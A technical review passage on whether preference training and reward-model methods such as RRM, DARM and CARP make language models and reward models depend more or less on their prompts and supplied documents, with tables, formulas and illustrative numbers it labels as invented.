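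In a more direct test of the explanation, separate agents were trained on prompts from each quarter of the variance ranking. Success was 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% from the highest quarter to the lowest, and the mutual information measure fell from 0.95 to 0.73. This supports the idea that prompts with little variation in reward weaken the connection between input and reasoning. But success doesn't always depend on that connection. When Wang and colleagues kept every prompt but trained only on its best and worst attempts, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

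### Using the test after preference training

These agents learned from task rewards rather than human preferences. The recovery test also works for preference-trained models, because it needs only inputs, outputs and the model's probabilities, but the failure may occur at a different rate in those models.

The filter may not transfer well either. A reward model that favours long responses can give very different scores to answers to the same question because their lengths differ. Filtering by variance would keep such prompts, even though the preference doesn't depend on the context.

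In the terminal example, the test could detect a fall in the mutual information between user and answer. With equal numbers of beginners and experts, this is 0.53 bits under the reference model, which gives each group the suitable answer 90% of the time. Training on the fixed reward gap of 2 in favour of the tutorial lowers it to 0.31 bits at $\beta = 1$ and 0.07 bits at $\beta = 0.5$, because more experts get the tutorial too, so the answer is less informative about the user.

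A batch of ordinary questions would probably miss this change, because an answer about hidden files is easy to distinguish from an answer about bread even if the model ignores the user's expertise. To test whether the model uses facts about the user, the batch should contain the same question with different user descriptions, and to test whether it uses a retrieved document, the same question with different documents.

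### Diversity across inputs

An older approach compares how varied a model's outputs are within and across inputs. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. Let $O_i$ be the set of summaries of post $i$, $o_i$ the first summary in that set, and $D$ a measure of diversity. They calculated

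$$D_{\text{per-input}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad D_{\text{across-input}} = D(\{o_1, \dots, o_N\})$$

They used three measures for $D$, based on distinct word sequences, distances between sentence embeddings, and logical contradictions. On the first two, RLHF produced much lower per-input diversity than supervised fine-tuning, but only slightly lower across-input diversity. The measure based on contradictions showed no meaningful difference.

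Kirk and colleagues take the small drop in diversity across inputs as evidence that RLHF biases a model towards a particular style whatever the input. The reward model alone doesn't explain the drop, because using it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model did not reduce across-input diversity on the first two measures.

However, across-input diversity resembles $H(Z)$, which also includes the variety within each input. For sentence embeddings, subtracting per-input diversity from across-input diversity removes this variety exactly, leaving the spread between the average embeddings for different inputs. For example, if across-input diversity falls from 0.78 to 0.76 and per-input diversity falls from 0.45 to 0.25, this spread rises from 0.33 to 0.51.

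These numbers are invented, but the real results also show a large drop within inputs and a small drop across them. By this measure, the choice of post accounted for more of the variation in the summaries after RLHF than before. The finding is therefore poor evidence that RLHF made the model ignore its input. It also covers only summarisation, since initial tests on general instructions found no meaningful differences.

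### Reliance on supplied text

Researchers can test whether a model uses a document by supplying one that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining and checking whether its answer follows the document or the pretraining. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) ran this test throughout supervised instruction tuning, using false biographies, invented world events and instructions to end famous sayings with the wrong word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

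For Llama 2 7B, the share of answers that followed the context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks, including one for reading comprehension, kept rising long after the decline began. Pythia and Mistral models showed the same rise and fall.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline to training examples whose context repeats what the model already knows. Early in training, examples that require the context have the highest loss and dominate the updates. Once the model has learned them, it can further lower the loss on the other examples by relying on its memory. Removing all examples without a context did not prevent the decline. This fits the explanation, because many of the remaining contexts were redundant.

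The format of the prompt also matters. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared eight pretrained models with their official instruction-tuned versions. The models had to search a long, unrelated text for a hidden sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park. Most of the tuned models did worse than their pretrained versions when the prompt had the usual chat markers, which separate the user's text from the model's.

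Without these markers, the tuned models made far fewer errors. For example, Llama 2 13B Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. The tuned models had therefore kept much of their ability to find the sentence, but used it less in the chat format. Comparing a pretrained model given plain text with a tuned model given a chat prompt mixes the effect of the format with the effect of training.

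More recent experiments vary the context in the training data. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (March 2026), Lee, Yoon and colleagues trained three base models on the same instructions, with or without relevant documents. In tests that included documents, the models trained with documents scored an average of 5.5 percentage points higher across 11 datasets than those trained without. They scored 12 to 21 points higher on a dataset whose documents contradict common knowledge. In tests without documents, they did worse than the models trained without documents.

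Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) separated the effect of the context's relevance from the effect of its length in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each with eight documents. None, half or all of the documents came from the same field as the question. Training with a larger share of relevant documents improved accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer, but reduced it when there were no test documents or when they supported a wrong answer.

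Greater reliance on context isn't always an improvement, because a model that repeats an error from a document is also using its context. Adding context doesn't always increase reliance either. In small models trained on artificial tasks, adding examples to the context steadily increased reliance for operations on bits and strings, but not for modular arithmetic. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that reliance grows when using the context lowers the loss more easily than learning the rule does.

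### Comparing checkpoints before blaming preference training

Nearly all of these experiments with supplied text used supervised training without preference pairs. The exception is the comparison of official releases, some of which, including Llama 2 Chat, had also gone through RLHF. If a finished model makes little use of a document, the problem may therefore have started before preference training.

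In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared training stages by sampling 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. The table shows how much each stage changed the semantic diversity of these answers, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

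| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Comparing only the base and finished models would show a similar loss of diversity in both lines. DPO accounts for little of the loss in the Think line, where supervised training on reasoning from two teacher models had already removed most of the diversity. It accounts for much more in the Instruct line, where the supervised data came from more varied sources and left more diversity for DPO to remove. The two lines also used different DPO data, so the table doesn't show how much diversity DPO removes in general.

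These numbers measure variety within each input, so they don't show whether the outputs came to depend less on the prompt. Some of the lost variety was undesirable because it came from incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers on one programming benchmark, 38% of the drop remained.

In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein studied how the kinds of supplied text a model follows change from one training stage to the next. Supervised fine-tuning made four models more likely to follow texts that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. DPO largely reversed these tendencies in Llama 3.2 1B but strengthened the preference for similar wording in Llama 3.1 8B.

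Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this to the DPO data. The chosen examples overlapped with the question more than the rejected ones did, by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the larger model's data and 0.008 in the smaller model's. Their explanation is plausible, but the models also differed in size and supervised training data, and the pattern was less consistent on a fact-checking dataset. On the other two datasets, the smaller model's answers matched the supplied text about 80% to 90% of the time throughout training. Its training therefore seems to have changed which texts it followed more than how often it followed them.

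DPO can also increase a model's use of context when the preference pairs reward it. *Context-DPO* trains models to prefer answers that follow the supplied text. In tests reported by *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 22.5% to 67.7% on questions about texts with several altered facts. Qwen3 8B stayed at about 50%. Its scores changed by at most 0.3 points on every dataset in the comparison, so the training probably barely changed the model.

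To attribute a change to preference training, researchers need the checkpoints from immediately before and after it. They should give both checkpoints the same inputs in the same format and use the same sampling settings, because less random sampling alone can make outputs easier to match to their inputs. Checkpoints from during training also help, because the rise from 30% to 60% and fall to 35% in Llama 2 would look like a small improvement if researchers measured only at the start and end.

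Even a clear drop between the two checkpoints could come from the text of the chosen responses rather than from the comparisons. The image experiments controlled for training with the same number of ordinary training steps, and the same can be done here by training on the chosen responses alone.

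## Training changes that make reward models depend on the prompt

If reward models make mistakes because they underuse the prompt, training them to rely on it more should reduce those mistakes. The benefit should be largest on unfamiliar data, where shortcuts such as length are least reliable. The results of each new training method are therefore also evidence about whether underusing the prompt causes the mistakes.

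Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a training change made a reward model depend more on the prompt, because accuracy can also rise when training adds data or removes one bias in how the model judges responses. Researchers also need to measure how much the reward gap changes with the prompt, both before and after the training change. Mao and colleagues came close to doing this by tracking both components of the gap during prioritised training.

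### Adding responses to other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal $S$, which is how much better one response serves the prompt. The responses alone determine an artifact $A$, such as a difference in length or format. $S$ influences the preference label $C$, and $A$ may also influence it.

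Liu and colleagues want a reward model with no arrow from $A$ to $C$, but ordinary preference data can't always show whether the arrow exists. If the better response in every pair is also the longer one, a model that judges quality and a model that counts words fit the data equally well.

One remedy is to add comparisons that use responses to other prompts. For each prompt, the method draws two other examples at random. The resulting six responses, two to the prompt itself and four to the other prompts, form 15 pairs.

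| Responses in the pair | Pairs per prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both for this prompt | 1 | The original choice |
| One for this prompt, one for another | 8 | The response for this prompt wins |
| Both for other prompts | 6 | Tie |

In the eight mixed pairs, annotators originally chose half of the winners and half of the losers and rejected the rest, so a feature such as length no longer predicts the winner. Labeling the pairs this way assumes that even a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt.

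Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary model, based on Gemma 2 9B, on 700,000 comparisons. They ran it on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which left about 1.7 million pairs, roughly a third of those they checked. Ties between two irrelevant responses make up 43% of the new pairs, and the model's error on a tie reaches 0.2 when it favours either response with a probability of 70% or more. The model therefore did not necessarily prefer off-topic responses over relevant ones in the pairs that were kept.

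Training on the old and new pairs together raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. Almost all of the gain came from the Chat Hard category, where accuracy rose from 51.5%, close to guessing, to 65.6%. Changes in the other three categories nearly cancelled out. This fits the diagnosis, because many Chat Hard pairs contain a polished response to a similar but different instruction, which a model can reject only by checking the prompt.

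The new training set was more than three times as large as the old one. However, Liu and colleagues had found that one pass through the data worked best, so training longer on the old comparisons would probably not have produced the same gain.

They also used each reward model to choose training pairs for a DPO policy. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary model and 52.5% with RRM, and the average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. But ODIN, a method that only separates length from quality, reached 48.3%, so correcting for length alone achieved more than three quarters of the improvement. Leaving out the ties lowered RRM's win rate by less than a point.

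In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. When the two reward models selected the best of several responses, RRM picked ones with this opening less often than the ordinary model did. This shows that RRM relies less on one feature of the response. None of these experiments deletes or swaps the prompt after training, so they do not measure how much the model's preferences depend on the prompt.

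### Learning the topic or learning a conditional preference

A model has to use the prompt to fit RRM's new labels, but recognising the topic is enough. Consider this rule:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 5 + b(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is on the topic of } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let $b(y)$ be 1 for a long response and −1 for a short one. An on-topic response then always scores higher than an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses tie, as the new labels require. If two on-topic responses differ in length, the longer one scores higher. In the terminal example, the rule scores the tutorial 2 points higher for both beginners and experts.

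Liu and colleagues present a proof that training on the full set of comparisons removes the arrow from $A$ to $C$. If the proof is meant to cover everything a model could learn, the rule above is a counterexample, because it still uses length to choose between relevant responses. But the rule has to remove its length bonus only for irrelevant responses, and removing it for all responses may be easier for a network to learn. RRM's policies produce shorter responses, which suggests that the bonus did become smaller.

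A reversal pair would expose this rule, because the rule scores the tutorial higher in both contexts. A random prompt swap would miss it. Both responses would become irrelevant and the gap would drop from 2 to 0, so the model would seem to depend strongly on its context.

Training on reversal pairs avoids the problem. Pitis and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on new reversal pairs, which directly measures whether its preferences depend on the context.

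*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* studies whether reward models correctly favour an answer when the retrieved text supports it and a refusal when the text is insufficient. Existing models did only slightly better than chance on a general test of such judgements, and most favoured shorter responses. DPO training on comparisons in which the better response depends on the document improved them, especially at recognising when to refuse.

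A general preference for refusals could account for the improvement on that part of the test, but not for the trained models' improvement at judging completeness. In the legal tests, the results depended on both the amount of data and how the researchers constructed it, and adding pairs balanced for length helped.

### Rewarding information about the context

In *DARM*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build dependence on the context into the training objective. They report that ordinary training goes wrong on subsets of data where response quality depends only weakly on the context. These examples encourage the reward model to ignore the context, which lowers its accuracy.

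DARM adds a term to the loss that favours high conditional mutual information between the context $X$ and the predicted reward $R$, given the response $Y$:

$$I(X;R \mid Y) = H(R \mid Y) - H(R \mid X,Y)$$

If scores are rounded to a fixed precision and the model always gives the same score to the same context and response, the last term is zero. The rest is the uncertainty about a response's score when the context is unknown. This uncertainty is zero if the model ignores the context.

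A reward model's score can vary with the context while its preference between responses stays the same. The table uses the same two invented reward models as the earlier example of how the context effect cancels. The two prompts are equally likely, and each cell lists the value under the first prompt, then the second.

| Model | Score of response 1 | Score of response 2 | Gap | Information in each score | Information in the gap |
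|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B | 5, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, −2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Measuring information from single scores gives both models the maximum for two prompts, but only model B's preference depends on the prompt. Measuring the information in the gap between the two responses' scores, given both responses, solves this problem.

Most responses in a preference dataset appear with only one prompt, so an obvious way to estimate the information is to score each response under prompts from other examples. If those prompts are chosen at random, a model can do well by recognising the topic. It would have to use the user's expertise if the prompts differed only in that respect.

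Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that DARM scores responses more accurately and consistently than strong baselines on familiar and unfamiliar data, and that it produces better policies after RLHF. Their ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time, indicate that each part is necessary. The improvement on unfamiliar data would be expected if the diagnosis is correct.

They also report that DARM is more robust to variation in the context, which is different from depending on the context. A preference is robust if it stays the same when only the wording of the prompt changes, and context-dependent if it changes when the request does.

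*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) discourages reward scores from carrying information about response attributes such as length. If the prompt already affects the scores, this can let it decide more comparisons, but it doesn't teach the model a preference that depends on the prompt if the model lacks one.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

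Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, published in April, measure how much a response reveals about its prompt. Their method, CARP, works in three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a language model's internal activity using a small number of active features, encodes the response.
2. A linear decoder predicts the language model's internal representation of the prompt from those features.
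3. The squared distance between the predicted and actual representations gives an error, $e(x,y)$, which is low if the response reflects the prompt well.

Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Responses to the same prompt differ in style but share a subject, which should teach the decoder to rely on the subject. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini make responses longer or more flattering. The original had a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. For a decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each, the figure was 83.3%, so varied responses helped more than additional prompts.

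The error was almost useless for predicting human preferences, since the chosen response had the lower error in only 48.7% of pairs. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error adds information the human labels lack. But the result also suggests that the error mostly measures relevance and can't help a model learn which of two relevant responses suits a particular user.

CARP adds the difference between the two errors to the reward gap in the loss:

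$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CARP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,[e(x,y_w) - e(x,y_l)]\big)$$

The added term is negative when the chosen response has the lower error, so the reward gap has to grow further before the loss becomes small. If the chosen response has the higher error, the term already makes the loss small, and the model learns less from that pair. The decoder stays fixed, and the term takes effect only after the first pass through the data.

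The constant $k$ is 64,000 for the 9B model, so a difference in error of just 0.0001 adds or subtracts 6.4. For a pair with no reward gap, this changes the gradient strength from the usual 0.5 to 0.998 when the chosen response has the lower error, and to 0.002 when it has the higher error. In a published example about tacos, a gushing rewrite raised the error by 0.0054, which is over fifty times larger than that 0.0001 difference.

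At these values, CARP works almost like a filter, training hard on some pairs and skipping others. Part of its benefit might come from training on fewer or easier pairs. Shuffling the errors between pairs would test this, because it would keep the filtering but break its connection to the prompt.

Lu and colleagues also reran RRM on their own data. The table shows each method's change on RewardBench, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training in the same experiment.

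| Method and model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, Gemma 2 9B, original experiment | −1.3 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| RRM, Gemma 2 9B, rerun | +0.8 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |
| RRM, Gemma 2 2B, rerun | −1.4 | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 |
| CARP, Gemma 2 9B | −1.7 | +5.5 | −1.5 | +7.0 |
| CARP, Gemma 2 2B | −0.8 | +4.2 | −4.2 | +5.4 |

With every comparison counted equally, CARP raised the 9B model's accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, and RRM raised it to 85.9%. On the 2B model, RRM reached 75.5% and CARP reached 74.5%. Lu and colleagues chose $k$ by its results on RewardBench itself, which favours CARP. Still, three of the four values they tried improved the 9B model by at least 2.4 points.

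Scores on Chat Hard improved in every row, which is the best support for the diagnosis in these results. RRM gained on safety and lost on reasoning in the original experiment, but did the opposite in the rerun. The rerun used a tenth of the data. It also used a reward model that scores responses one at a time, so Lu and colleagues had to handle ties differently. Because the safety and reasoning results changed direction with the set-up, they are weak evidence that neglect of the prompt caused the errors in those categories.

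Lu and colleagues also ran more specific tests on the finished reward models, using rewritten responses. They lengthened each response, shortened the longer version again, and wrote a long version that drifted slightly off topic. When they compared the long and short versions, the ordinary 9B model scored one of the two lengths higher in 75% of pairs. With CARP, this fell to 52%, so length had almost no effect on which version scored higher.

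When both versions were long, the ordinary model preferred the on-topic one 50% of the time, compared with 64% for CARP. For the 2B model, the figure rose from 40% to 56%. This comes closer to measuring context dependence than overall accuracy does, but the prompt never changes. In a published example about the Kardashians, the drifting version is also longer, so a weaker preference for length might explain part of the improvement. A better test would keep the same two responses and add a second prompt that the drifting version answers better.

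Using CARP to pick the best of eight responses improved the final output only slightly. The length-adjusted win rate was 49.9%, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary reward model.

### Too much dependence on the prompt

A reward model can also follow the prompt too closely. Harmful requests are a problem for CARP because a dangerous answer matches the request better than a refusal does. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the added term for the roughly 7% of training pairs in which the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005.

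Even with this limit, the 2B model's safety accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. Raising the limit to 1, which practically removes it, lowered safety accuracy to 66% and overall accuracy to 67%, compared with 72% from ordinary training. Lu and colleagues warn that CARP may reward answers that are on topic but false. A response might also lower its error just by restating the question.

Training can also make a model sensitive to irrelevant wording. "How do I list hidden files in the terminal?" and "What's the terminal command for showing hidden files?" mean the same thing, so the difference in reward between the tutorial and the one-liner should be about the same for both. But a training term that rewards any dependence on the context also rewards the model for making that difference vary between the two questions.

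Researchers can detect this by applying the paraphrase test to the reward gap. To interpret the result, they also need to know how much a relevant change moves the gap, as in this invented example.

| Model | Gap moves after a paraphrase | Gap moves when a beginner becomes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| After it, sensitive to the user's needs | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| After it, sensitive to all wording | 2.1 | 2.5 |

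The two trained models would receive the same score on a test that changed only the user's expertise. Wording can also carry relevant information. For instance, technical jargon in a paraphrase may suggest a more experienced user, in which case the gap should change.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) build a similar check into training. Their method, DynaCF, makes edits that preserve meaning, measures how much the reward gap changes and whether the preference flips, and gives less weight to the examples most sensitive to these edits. But a model that ignores the prompt entirely passes every paraphrase test, so stability is a good sign only if the preference also reverses when the request changes in a way that should reverse it.

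*LongR* (2026) includes a small test of this kind for a reward that scores quotations from long documents. The researchers worried that the reward might favour rare text, such as a random identifier, even when it was irrelevant to the question. They therefore used two facts with random identifiers and asked for each in turn. The quotation containing the requested fact tended to rank higher, which a preference for rare text or for one particular quotation could not explain.
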